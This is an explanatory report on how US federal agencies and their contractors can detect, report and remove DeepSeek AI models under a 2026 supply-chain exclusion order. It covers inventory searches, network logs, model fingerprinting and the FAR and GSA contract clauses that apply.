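Chinese open-weight models are much more common in American business. On November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), which focuses on Chinese open-weight models in American companies' consumer platforms. The chairs found that these models are already widely used but that much of their use is hard to track. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they explain that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin.

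The chairs reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, because someone may download a model and never run it, or serve millions of customers from a single download.

The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based servers, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than minor use of 25 families of Chinese models, and it set $5,000 of computing costs as the minimum for a use to count. An agency should not copy that cutoff, because the order has no minimum and a small DeepSeek model on an employee's laptop costs almost nothing to run.

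The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model it described as a much cheaper rival to the best American models. Anysphere later acknowledged that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The chairs noted that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

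The developer had noticed an internal model name that contained the word "kimi". A programmer using Cursor normally would have seen only "Composer 2", the name of an American company's own product. Finding the clue was also partly luck, because Anysphere could have chosen an internal name without "kimi" in it.

Composer 2 does not run DeepSeek's weights, so the middle reading does not cover it, and Airbnb and DoorDash are not typical federal software suppliers. The chairs also support wider restrictions on Chinese AI, and they chose the three companies as illustrations. Their report therefore can't show how many federal products contain a DeepSeek model. But the Cursor case shows that an American vendor can sell a well-known product without customers knowing its base model, and a vendor could do the same with DeepSeek's weights.

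### A search in six steps

It makes sense for an agency to search its existing records first and to end by testing the products it cannot examine any other way. The table shows what each step can find.

| Step | Employees using DeepSeek's app or API | Model the agency rents from a US host | Weights on the agency's machines | Model inside a vendor's online product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventories | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | The product, but usually not its model |
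| 2. Network traffic | Yes, on agency networks | No | At most the download | No |
| 3. Code and cloud settings | Yes, in the agency's own software | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| 4. Stored files | The installed app | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Questions to vendors | No | Not needed | Yes, if a vendor installed them | Yes, if the vendor knows and answers truthfully |
| 6. Output tests | No | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | A clue |

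DHS did not specifically require any of these steps, but an agency can hardly meet its duty to remove DeepSeek's models without some kind of search. Other federal policies require parts of the first two steps and touch on the fifth, and the rest is good practice.

### 1. AI and software inventories

The main records for finding DeepSeek models are agencies' lists of their AI uses. President Trump ordered agencies to make these lists in 2020 through Executive Order 13960, and a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, requires agencies to update them at least once a year. Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses for 2024.

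An official can search the list for "DeepSeek" in a few minutes, but is unlikely to find much. The instructions for the 2024 inventory included a question about whether the agency had developed a system in-house or under contract, but no separate question about the base model. An entry might read "tool that summarises public comments" and name the vendor at most. The list is more useful as a source of products to check in the later steps.

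The annual inventory also has gaps. Executive Order 13960 left out AI research and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so a vendor could add a DeepSeek-based writing feature to ordinary office software without the agency having to list it. Because the inventory is annual, it may also miss recently added features.

Software inventories give agencies some of the information they need to find DeepSeek models. OMB's January 2026 memorandum on software and hardware security, M-26-05, requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of both. Since 2023, CISA has required civilian agencies to scan their networks for devices every seven days. These records can show that a laptop has Ollama or another program for running models, but usually not which models the employee downloaded. The Energy Department told FedScoop that it reviews all applications used on its networks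 through a supply chain risk program, which should make unfamiliar AI tools easier to notice.

Purchase records are worth searching too, because a cloud provider's bill should list a rented model even if nobody reported it to the AI inventory.

### 2. Network traffic to DeepSeek

DHS only encouraged traffic monitoring, as an interim precaution, but OMB requires agencies to keep the underlying network logs. Its 2021 memorandum M-21-31 told them to keep most of these logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. In early December 2026, an agency that did so could search back to about June 2024, which covers the whole period since R1's release.

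An agency can search its records of address lookups for DeepSeek's site names. A computer looks up a site's numerical address by name before it opens the website or calls its API. Encryption hides the prompt, but the computer usually still sends the site's name unencrypted when it connects. The agency can then trace the connection to a device and ask its user, or the team that runs the software on it, what happened.

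DeepSeek uses several web addresses, so the agency needs a full list of them. A Transportation Department official told FedScoop that the department initially had trouble blocking them all. The Agriculture Department relied on a Microsoft security service that keeps risk ratings for online applications. An agency that uses this service doesn't have to compile the list itself, but it depends on Microsoft's categories.

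A connection to DeepSeek does not prove that anyone used one of its models, because an employee might have opened the company's website to read about it. Repeated overnight connections from a server to DeepSeek's API are much stronger evidence, because they probably come from software built to use the API.

Traffic monitoring can't detect a US-hosted copy. If an agency's software uses a DeepSeek model hosted by Amazon, the logs show a connection to Amazon, much as they would for any other model there. The logs also don't record a vendor's own connection to DeepSeek or anything an employee does on a phone's mobile connection. Downloading R1 from Hugging Face usually leaves a record of a large download from that site but not of the model's name. A clean result therefore shows little more than that nobody contacted DeepSeek directly from the agency's network.

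### 3. Code and cloud settings

Searching code and cloud settings for model names is the best way to find DeepSeek models that an agency's own programmers have used, including those on US clouds.

The code search should cover programs, configuration files and the stored settings that hold API addresses and keys. Searching for "DeepSeek" will turn up some matches that don't matter, because software such as the Transformers library can include files for running DeepSeek's models even if no one has ever run them. A line that sends prompts to a named DeepSeek model is much better evidence of use.

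Some programs refer to a model by a name the agency chose. Microsoft lets customers name each model they set up, so the code might contain only "letter-helper" while the cloud settings list the model as DeepSeek-V3.2. Administrators should therefore search the code and also the settings in every account any office has opened.

Cloud logs can show past use of DeepSeek models. AWS records calls to Bedrock models, including each model's identifier, in an activity log called CloudTrail, but the standard history covers only 90 days. An agency that searched it in early December 2026 would see nothing from before September unless it had arranged to keep the records longer.

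This search can miss a model that the agency imported itself. AWS lets customers load their own weights into Bedrock, and in early 2025 it published instructions for doing this with DeepSeek's Llama-based distilled models. An imported model has whatever name the customer gave it, so the agency needs to find the original files. The search also can't reach a vendor's code or cloud account.

### 4. Stored model files

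Inspecting stored files is also good practice for most agencies, and the Department of Energy has a separate reason to do it because it bans the weights. The search should cover laptops, shared drives, cloud storage and research computers, because a copy of the weights is on the agency's systems even if nobody is running it.

The full R1 is hard to overlook because its 163 weight files take up nearly 700 gigabytes, but the smallest distilled model takes up only about one gigabyte when compressed. File names don't always identify the model. Ollama, for example, stores weights under a long string of letters and numbers and keeps the model's ordinary name in a separate small file.

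Three kinds of evidence can identify a model whose file name has changed.

**Hashes**, also called checksums, give the most certain match. Hugging Face lists one for each large file. If a stored file's hash matches one listed for R1, the file is almost certainly a copy. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so quantised versions and retrained ones such as R1 1776 do not match.

**The configuration file** describes the model's structure. Someone can edit the model's name in it, but the weights won't run unless the dimensions are correct. V3 and R1 have 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and, in most layers, 256 "experts" (groups of weights that the model selects from for each token). Moonshot's Kimi K2 has the same number of layers and the same width, which could cause a false alarm, but it has 384 experts.

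**The tokenizer** splits text into the pieces that a model processes. V3 and R1 have room for 129,280 pieces, compared with 163,840 for K2. The tokenizer is especially useful for identifying distill models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. That model's configuration file describes an ordinary Llama model, but its tokenizer contains DeepSeek's markers for the start of a text and the user's turn, written with unusual wide vertical bars. A developer who retrained the model could replace those markers.

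If the files give conflicting evidence, specialists can compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for whether two models started from separate random weights. Developers normally begin training with random weights, and patterns from those initial weights survive long retraining. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

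However, the tests show that two models are related but not which came first. An American company's Llama model would appear related to DeepSeek's Llama-based distill model because both started with Meta's weights. An investigator would have to check whether the suspect model is closer to DeepSeek's version than to Meta's. The tests also require the model's weights, which an agency does not have for a vendor's online product.

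### 5. An AI bill of materials from the vendor

For most online products, the best evidence an agency can get is the vendor's answer about which models the product uses. An AI bill of materials makes that answer specific by listing the product's models, data and software components in machine-readable form. Many vendors already produce similar lists for ordinary software. Two widely used formats for these lists can describe AI models, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024.

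Neither the order nor general federal policy requires agencies to collect a bill of materials. OMB's M-26-05 lets agencies decide whether to require a software bill of materials in their contracts. OMB guidance from December 2025 tells agencies that buy large language models to obtain a model card or similar documentation, which may name the base model. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairs recommended a standard for recording models' origins and an AI bill of materials.

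Not every bill of materials would answer the question. One for Cursor could have listed "Composer 2, supplied by Anysphere", which would have been true and no help at all. The agency should ask for:

- the exact name and version of every model the product can use, including fallbacks
- the model that each one started from, traced back to the first developer
- the company that runs each model, and where
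- hashes of the weight files, if the vendor has them

The second item matters most for retrained models. CycloneDX has a field for a model's ancestors, but a vendor can leave it blank and still produce a valid file. A blank field therefore does not show that the vendor trained the model from scratch, and an agency should treat the question as unanswered.

An honest vendor's bill of materials can also be wrong. A vendor that buys its AI feature from another company may not know which model that company uses. The list also describes the product only as it was when the vendor wrote the list, and a routing service can change models between two prompts. Whether the vendor has to answer an agency's questions at all depends mainly on its contract.

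The agency can ask for evidence to support the vendor's list of models, such as a cloud bill or a log that names the model used for each request in a sample. The vendor is less likely to make an accidental error in these records than in a questionnaire. It can remove other customers' details before sharing the records.

### 6. Tests of the product's outputs

If a vendor will not say which model its product uses, or its answer seems doubtful, the agency can send the product prompts and try to identify the model from its replies. No known federal policy requires this. OMB requires agencies to test whether high-impact AI works properly before they use it, but that requirement does not cover identifying which company made the model.

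Testers should use invented text, because a product that connects to DeepSeek would send their prompts to China. They should also check that the contract allows the tests.

The simplest test is to ask the product what model it uses, but the answer is weak evidence either way. A vendor can instruct the model to give a different name, and models often repeat names that appear in their training data. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

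Asking about subjects that China censors works slightly better. A refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings may suggest a Chinese model, but not which one. A normal answer does not rule out DeepSeek, since Perplexity's R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer such questions.

Some products report how many tokens each prompt used. Different tokenizers split the same unusual text differently, so testers can compare the product's counts with those from DeepSeek's public tokenizer. The instructions that a vendor adds to each prompt increase the total, but testers can correct for this by subtracting one prompt's count from another's. This test may not reveal a distill model, because those models split ordinary text the way Llama or Qwen does.

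#### Fingerprinting a model from its text

Researchers have developed more systematic tests, known as fingerprinting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that identifies which of five chatbots, including DeepSeek, wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier kept much of its accuracy when another model had rewritten or translated the text, so light editing by a vendor would probably not hide which model wrote the text.

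The classifier only had to choose among five known models, though, and an agency does not know in advance which models are possible. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) describes a system trained at the detection company Copyleaks on text from four model families other than DeepSeek's. The system attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. An agency that relied on such a tool might clear a product that runs R1.

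Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap*, a tool that identifies a model by analysing its answers to a few questions, chosen because different models tend to answer them in recognisably different ways. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers designed it for finished applications, in which a vendor may have added instructions or documents to the prompt. That makes it closer to what an agency needs, but someone would have to keep adding new models, since a tool last updated in 2025 would have no sample of DeepSeek V4.

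Retrained models are harder to identify. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tried to determine from outputs alone whether one model derived from another. They tested more than 600 models and found 80 to 90% of the derived ones, and 90 to 95% of the models they flagged were derived. But the largest model they tested had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than R1. A federal inventory would also probably contain a much smaller share of DeepSeek-derived models than their collection did of related ones, so a larger share of an agency's flags would be wrong.

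Distillation causes a problem that a more accurate test would not solve. A model trained on R1's answers may write like R1, so a test may flag it. Flagging it would be correct on the broad reading of the ban but a false alarm on the middle one. Outputs alone may not be enough to distinguish a distilled model from R1 itself, so the agency has to ask how the developer made the model.

#### Detecting a swapped model

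A vendor may also claim to use one model but run another. If the claimed model is open-weight, testers can run their own copy and compare its replies with the product's. Language models choose words partly at random, so identical models give different replies to the same prompt. Testers therefore collect several replies to each prompt and compare the overall patterns.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this method on altered versions of open models. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across different kinds of alteration. They then tested 31 commercially hosted versions of four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

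Quantisation or changes to the software can alter a model's replies, so the companies behind those 11 versions had not necessarily swapped in another developer's model. If a vendor claims to run Meta's Llama 70B and its product fails the test, the vendor might be running DeepSeek's Llama-based version, or it might have compressed Meta's model to save money. The testers could then compare the product with DeepSeek's version, and a close match would be a good reason to question the vendor further.

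A vendor that wanted to hide a model swap could make it much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods against services that swapped models in different ways. Methods that used only the output text worked poorly when a service used a quantised copy or sent only some requests to the substitute. A vendor could cause the second problem unintentionally if its routing service used DeepSeek only when other models were busy. Testers would be more likely to detect this if they spread their prompts over several days and times of day.

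The researchers had more success with log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. They contain much more information than the finished text, but many services do not provide them, so an agency could ask for access in its contract.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency has 300 AI features in its vendors' products and, unknown to the agency, 6 of them run DeepSeek models. It tests all 300. The test catches 90% of the features that run DeepSeek and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for a real test:

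correct flags = 6 × 0.90 = 5.4

false alarms = 294 × 0.05 = 14.7

The agency would get about 20 flags, of which about 5 would be correct and 15 would be false alarms. A flagged feature would therefore have only about a 27% chance of running DeepSeek, even though the test catches 90% of the features that do. Most flags would be false alarms because 294 of the 300 features do not run DeepSeek, and the test wrongly flags 5% of them.

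A flag is a reason to ask the vendor whether a product uses a DeepSeek model, but it does not prove that it does. If the agency removed all 20 flagged products without asking, it would probably lose about 15 that were unrelated to DeepSeek. Repeating the test would not necessarily help, because a model that was flagged because its developer trained it on R1's outputs would probably be flagged again.

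A clean result is more informative. Of the roughly 280 features that the test did not flag, an average of 0.6 would run DeepSeek, so the chance that any one of them does would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. That may be low enough for a tool that summarises public documents, but perhaps not for an agent that can read employees' email.

The agency would do better to question vendors first and test only the products still in doubt. Suppose documentation confirms or rules out DeepSeek for 270 of the features, and 3 of the other 30 run DeepSeek. The same test would then produce about 2.7 correct flags and 1.4 false alarms, so about two in three flags would be right. The agency could investigate four flags in much more detail than twenty, for example by asking each vendor for the log of a particular test prompt.

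## What contractors and model hosts must check and report

The DeepSeek order applies to companies through a standard contract clause on FASCSA orders. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for agencies, add the clause. It requires a contractor to keep banned products out of its federal work, check for new orders and report what it finds. The clause is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download for free.

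### Which clause a contract contains

Two versions of the clause are in use. The older one, FAR's *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), was still in the official text after the March 2026 update. The newer one, 52.240-91, is in a rewritten Part 40 of the FAR, which combines the rules on Kaspersky, TikTok, Huawei and FASCSA orders. The Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026) reproduces the newer text.

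Agencies have adopted the rewrite through class deviations, which let a whole agency depart from the official FAR. The Treasury's *Class Deviation No. 2025-00021* (Monico, 2025) tells contracting officers to use the newer clause in new contracts from November 3, 2025, and lets them decide whether to change existing ones. DHS did the same in its *FAR Class Deviation 25-23*. A company can easily have the older clause in one contract and the newer one in another.

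Some older contracts may have neither. The interim rule that created 52.204-30, in the Federal Register (2023), applied to solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from December 4, 2023. Among existing contracts, it required officers to add the clause only to indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency places orders over time. A company working under an ordinary contract from 2022 might have no duties on FASCSA orders unless an officer has since added them.

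In June 2026, the FAR Council proposed making the rewrite permanent and renumbering the clause as 52.240-3, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026). The council was not known to have issued a final rule by early December.

| Duty | Older clause, 52.204-30 | Newer clause, 52.240-91 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out banned products | In anything the company provides or uses in performing the contract | Same |
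| Search SAM.gov for new orders | At least every three months | Same |
| Make a reasonable inquiry | Information in the company's possession, no audit | Same |
| Send a first report | Within 3 business days | Within 72 hours |
| Send a follow-up report | Within 10 business days of the first report | Within 72 hours of finding information that the first report lacked |
| Pass the terms to subcontractors | All except the SAM.gov search | All FASCSA terms except the SAM.gov search |

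### The inquiry, the reports and the subcontractors

The "reasonable inquiry" covers information a company already has. A software vendor would have to check its invoices, design documents and cloud settings, but would not have to hire an auditor or run an internal audit. The FAR Council's proposal would make clear that contractors need not gather information outside their possession, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules*.

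That limit helps a vendor that bought its AI feature from another company and was never told which model the feature uses. But the ban itself has no exception for a contractor that did not know, so a vendor could make a proper inquiry, find nothing and still be supplying a banned product. It would also be unwise to avoid finding out, because the False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment and treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

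Contractors must search SAM.gov for the phrase "FASCSA order" at least once every three months, or more often if the contracting officer tells them to. SAM.gov, the System for Award Management, is the government's database of contractors and of companies barred from federal contracts.

A contractor's deadline for reporting a banned product depends on the clause. If an engineer discovers a DeepSeek model at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the first report is due on Wednesday under the older clause, but by 4 p.m. on Monday under the newer one, because its 72-hour period includes the weekend.

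Both clauses require the contractor to report the contract number and the product's brand and model number. The model number field is meant for equipment, so for an AI product the sensible entry is the exact version, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, and the company that runs it. The newer clause also requires the contractor to describe what the product does, how that affects the risk, and whether a permitted alternative exists. The older clause instead requires the contractor to explain in the follow-up how it had tried to prevent the problem and what more it will do.

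A contractor must put the terms into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software, but subcontractors do not have to search SAM.gov for new orders. The main contractor does have to search, but it may not know that a supplier several companies down the chain uses a DeepSeek model. The model could therefore go unreported for months without either company necessarily breaking a rule.

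When a contracting officer adds a new order to a contract, the contractor can ask for a waiver, but it must name the product and explain why it uses it. The officer can decline to pursue the request. Only the agency can take it further, which for the DeepSeek order means asking CISA for an exception.

### When the order binds a contract

The order has no single start date for companies. If an agency issued its solicitation before DHS issued the order, the order binds the resulting contract only once the contracting officer adds it, usually by modifying the contract. Under Part 40, the office that needs the product decides whether to add the order. Once the office decides to add it, the officer should make the change within six months or record why that was impossible. Part 40 sets no deadline for the office to decide.

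Both clauses require a contractor that learns of a new order to check its products and report any that the order covers, even if the order isn't in its contract. A vendor could therefore have to report a DeepSeek model that its contract still lets it supply. This is sensible because the agency must remove the product under its own instructions from DHS, and to do that it needs to know the product is there.

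Contracts from solicitations issued between July 24 and October 19, 2026, are the most awkward because DHS had issued the order but not yet published it. Under the newer rules, a bidder represents that it will not provide or use anything banned by an applicable order in effect on the solicitation date. Bidders are told to check SAM.gov and the solicitation for orders. If the DeepSeek order was in neither, a bidder could have made an untrue statement with no way of discovering it. A contracting officer would have little reason to penalise the bidder for that, but the company should check its products now.

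Public accounts of the DeepSeek order do not establish whether SAM.gov lists it, or since when. Contractors have good reason to expect it there, since the Acronis order was listed, according to PilieroMazza. Anyone can check by searching SAM.gov.

The answer affects how soon a contractor has to act. A company that last searched SAM.gov on October 15, 2026, would not have to search again until January 15, 2027, and could argue that it had no duty to inquire before then. But the duty to inquire begins when the contractor "identifies" a new order. The older clause does not limit this to orders found in SAM.gov, so a company whose lawyers read about the ban in the news in October has probably identified it.

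Law firms do not appear to have published advice on the DeepSeek order in the weeks after October 19, so contractors have to rely on advice about similar cases. According to Morgan Lewis, after the Acronis order the General Services Administration (GSA) told contractors to check their contracts and catalogues for Acronis products and to plan regular communication with subcontractors. Such communication would close the gap between a main contractor and its supplier. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, which also deals with an AI model, although an American one, advises contractors to list where they use Anthropic's technology in federal contracts, subcontracts and commercial work, identify the affected agencies, and plan how to stop using it or confine it to other work.

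### Whether free weights come from an excluded "source"

The clause bans covered articles that an order prohibits, as well as products or services "produced or provided by a source" that an order prohibits. A source is any "supplier, or potential supplier, of products or services, at any tier" outside the federal government. A contractor that uses DeepSeek's API is clearly using a service that an excluded source provides. It is less clear whether a contractor that has downloaded R1 from Hugging Face and runs it on its own server is using a product that an excluded source produced or provided.

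The ban covers what a source *produced* as well as what it provided. DeepSeek trained R1, so it produced the weights no matter who delivered them. This means it does not help a contractor much to argue that DeepSeek provided it with nothing. The argument has some force, because the contractor signed no contract with DeepSeek, paid it no money and may have downloaded the weights from someone else's copy.

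A better argument is that DeepSeek is not a "source" here. A source normally supplies a particular customer, whereas DeepSeek published its model weights under a license open to everybody, does not know that the contractor has them and has no continuing role. On this view, DeepSeek is only the author of weights that someone downloads, though it is a source when it sells API access.

That is hard to accept because the definition includes potential suppliers and suppliers "at any tier", so it does not require a direct relationship. DHS also listed its warning about the models themselves among the risks from DeepSeek as a source. Once the secretary has named DeepSeek as a source, a contractor can hardly argue that it stops being one whenever its product is free. The same argument would have allowed contractors to use a free version of a banned antivirus program.

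The FAR Council's proposal would define "produced", in the separate rules on Chinese telecommunications equipment, as manufactured, designed, developed or licensed intellectual property, according to Wiley's alert on the proposal. DeepSeek both developed and licensed its weights. The definition would not apply to FASCSA orders, but it shows how the FAR Council understands the word.

A contractor should assume that it cannot use unmodified DeepSeek weights on a civilian agency's contract, even on its own machines. This conclusion is firmer than any about the third-party phrase because it rests on DHS's exclusion of DeepSeek itself.

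#### Models and products that another company made

It is less certain whether the ban covers retrained models. Perplexity made R1 1776 from DeepSeek's weights, so either company could be called its producer. The newer clause offers a good argument that the producer is Perplexity. Its Kaspersky ban uses the words "in whole or in part", but its terms on FASCSA orders have no similar wording, which suggests the drafters did not mean those terms to cover every product with a part from an excluded source.

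The government could answer that an agency using R1 1776 is still using a modified version of a product that DeepSeek produced. It could also rely on the other half of the ban, which applies to covered articles, including products with embedded technology.

One problem with that route is that only the removal instruction mentions third-party products. The clause defines a FASCSA order to include removal orders, which suggests that a contractor may not supply an article that an agency must remove. But a contractor's own laptop is not normally an agency system. If an engineer runs R1 1776 on that laptop while writing a report for the Treasury, the order does not clearly prohibit it, even on the middle reading, unless the model counts as DeepSeek's own product.

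The statutory definition of information technology leaves out "equipment acquired by a Federal contractor incidental to a Federal contract", so some of a contractor's ordinary office technology may not be a covered article. This exception would not exempt R1 itself, because the ban on an excluded source extends to "any products or services", whether or not they are covered articles.

DHS could settle most of this by stating whether it regards a model retrained from DeepSeek's weights as a DeepSeek product. Until it does, a contractor that wants to use such a model on federal work should ask the contracting officer in writing.

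### Federal work and a contractor's own business

A contractor can generally keep using DeepSeek for its commercial customers, because the ban covers only what the contractor provides or uses "as part of the performance of the contract". The newer clause sets this limit for FASCSA orders, but its rule on Huawei and similar telecommunications equipment bars a contractor's use of that equipment "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract".

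An airline that books federal travel and uses DeepSeek to plan its advertising is clearly not using it to perform the federal contract. The answer is less clear for tools that serve the whole company. A contractor's accountants might use a DeepSeek model to prepare invoices for every customer, including the Department of Justice. Preparing the Justice Department's invoice is arguably part of performing its contract, although the tool doesn't affect what the department receives.

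One practical test is whether an employee bills the time to a federal contract. If so, the tools used for that work are hard to describe as internal. The case for applying the ban to overhead work, such as payroll, is weaker. However, the clause does not mention billing, and some overhead work may carry more risk. An assistant that reads all of a company's email could send an agency's documents to China even if nobody billed the agency for it.

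If a company's programmers used a DeepSeek coding tool in 2025 to write software for the general market, and an agency bought the finished product in 2026, they did not use the tool to perform that contract. They would be using it to perform the contract if they wrote a special version for the agency with it.

### The GSA clause on AI

GSA, which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, has written its own AI clause. It applies alongside the FASCSA clause and covers more than DeepSeek. A contractor that complies with the GSA clause is still barred from supplying a product the DeepSeek order bans.

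GSA's first draft of its AI procurement clause, published on March 6, 2026, would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It would also have banned foreign AI systems and components, including open-source ones, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. GSA's *552.239-7001 Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". A Chinese model would have failed that test even if an American company ran it on its own servers, so there would have been little doubt that the draft barred third-party products built on DeepSeek's models from use on GSA contracts.

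Industry objected, and GSA issued a narrower draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins) lists the foreign-component ban among the main targets of criticism. The June draft covered only large language models and replaced the ban with an assessment of risk from foreign ownership. But contractors would have had to pass the draft's requirements down to everyone in the model's supply chain, including developers with no part in the contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

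That was impractical for open-weight models, because a vendor that downloads one has no contract with its developer in which to put the terms. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed the risk-based approach but called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed an alternative: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

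GSA largely took that approach in the final clause. The clause took effect on October 19, coincidentally the day DHS made the DeepSeek order public. GSA planned to add it to its main set of shared contracts on November 6, and contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation and intends to follow with a formal rule.

#### What the final clause requires on models and their origin

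The final clause applies when an agency buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, such as a chatbot or a writing tool, and the model handles government data. It does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. It therefore requires much less disclosure than the March draft would have.

The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Whether a contractor must pass them on to subcontractors depends on how open the model is:

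| Type | What the public can get | Must the contractor pass on the foreign-control terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | The design, weights, code and training data | No |
| Open-source component | Source code that anyone may use, change and share | No |
| Open-weight model | The weights, but not the training code and data | Yes |

DeepSeek's models belong in the last row because the company publishes their weights but not their training data. Its programming libraries, such as DeepGEMM, probably belong in the second row. R1's MIT license does not make it an open-source component under GSA's definition, because GSA defined models with public weights separately.

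DeepSeek probably would not sign the terms, but a vendor does not need it to if a US company runs the model. GSA defined a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. When Amazon hosts R1, Amazon handles the data and DeepSeek does not, so the vendor would pass the terms to Amazon, which can sign them.

Contractors must make their best efforts to vet these subcontractors and be able to show signed statements from them and records of the vetting. Contractors must also report a material violation within 72 hours. These duties should reveal some hidden models, because a supplier that must sign a statement about foreign control has to consider where its model came from.

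The clause is less useful for tracking later changes. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse. A switch from an American model to DeepSeek might do any of these, but a vendor could conclude that the new model was just as good and send no notice. Will also mentions no general duty to name every model. An agency that wants a full list, or notice of every change, should ask for it in the contract.

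Reactions to the final clause were warmer but still mixed. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw many improvements but also several areas that could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement. Most of the comments in the article are about political bias and government data, not foreign models.

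### A cloud host with DeepSeek in its catalogue

Suppose a US cloud company rents out 60 models, three of them from DeepSeek. Civilian agencies buy its service through a reseller that has a shared GSA contract. The reseller is the contractor and the cloud company is its subcontractor.

The cloud company first has to decide what it has "provided". If an agency's account could call a DeepSeek model, the company has arguably provided that model even if nobody used it. The newer clause supports this view because it requires contractors to report banned products they are going to provide as well as those they have provided. The company can check its own records to see which federal accounts had access to the model and which used it. The lack of an audit duty does not excuse it from checking, because it already has those records.

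If it finds a match, it should tell the reseller at once. Under the newer clause, the reseller then has 72 hours to report to the offices responsible for the shared contract and for each affected order. Part 40 requires GSA to modify the shared contract to remove the banned product, and the contractor must promptly remove the product when the officer gives notice.

The host doesn't have to delete DeepSeek from its catalogue. It can block the three models for federal accounts and keep renting all 60 to commercial customers. A separate catalogue for federal customers would be safer than a setting that each agency has to find for itself.

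The DeepSeek order could keep the models out of Defense Department purchases made through a shared contract, even though DHS has no power to bind the department directly. Under Part 40, the officer awarding a shared contract applies FASCSA orders from all three officials who can issue them.

Software vendors that rent DeepSeek models from the host are harder to deal with because some may sell to agencies without the host's knowledge, especially if they signed up on its standard online terms. The host could warn every customer that uses a DeepSeek model about the federal ban. The clause does not clearly require this, but it would take little effort and would reach vendors that have not searched SAM.gov.

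### A vendor with an undisclosed DeepSeek component

Suppose a vendor sells the Treasury a document search tool under a contract from early 2026 that contains the newer clause. The vendor buys the tool's summary feature from a smaller company, which uses DeepSeek-V3.2 on a US host and calls it "our summary engine".

In November 2026 the vendor learns of the order and searches its records. The supplier's contract and invoices mention only the summary engine. The vendor has probably made a reasonable inquiry at that point, and the clause does not oblige it to question the supplier. It should still ask which model the engine uses, because the records don't identify the model and the vendor has promised not to provide a banned product, even unknowingly.

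If the supplier replies on December 1 that it uses DeepSeek, the vendor has 72 hours from receiving the reply to report this to the Treasury. The report should name the model, the supplier and the host. It should also explain that the feature reads Treasury documents but sends nothing to DeepSeek, which the agency needs to know to judge how urgent the problem is.

The vendor may not have breached its contract yet. The agency issued the solicitation before July 24, so the order binds the vendor only after a contract modification. But if the vendor has learned the answer and does not report it, it immediately breaches the reporting duty. It would also be in a poor position when the Treasury adds the order to the contract or considers a renewal, because Part 40 bars agencies from renewing or extending contracts with companies that violate a FASCSA order.

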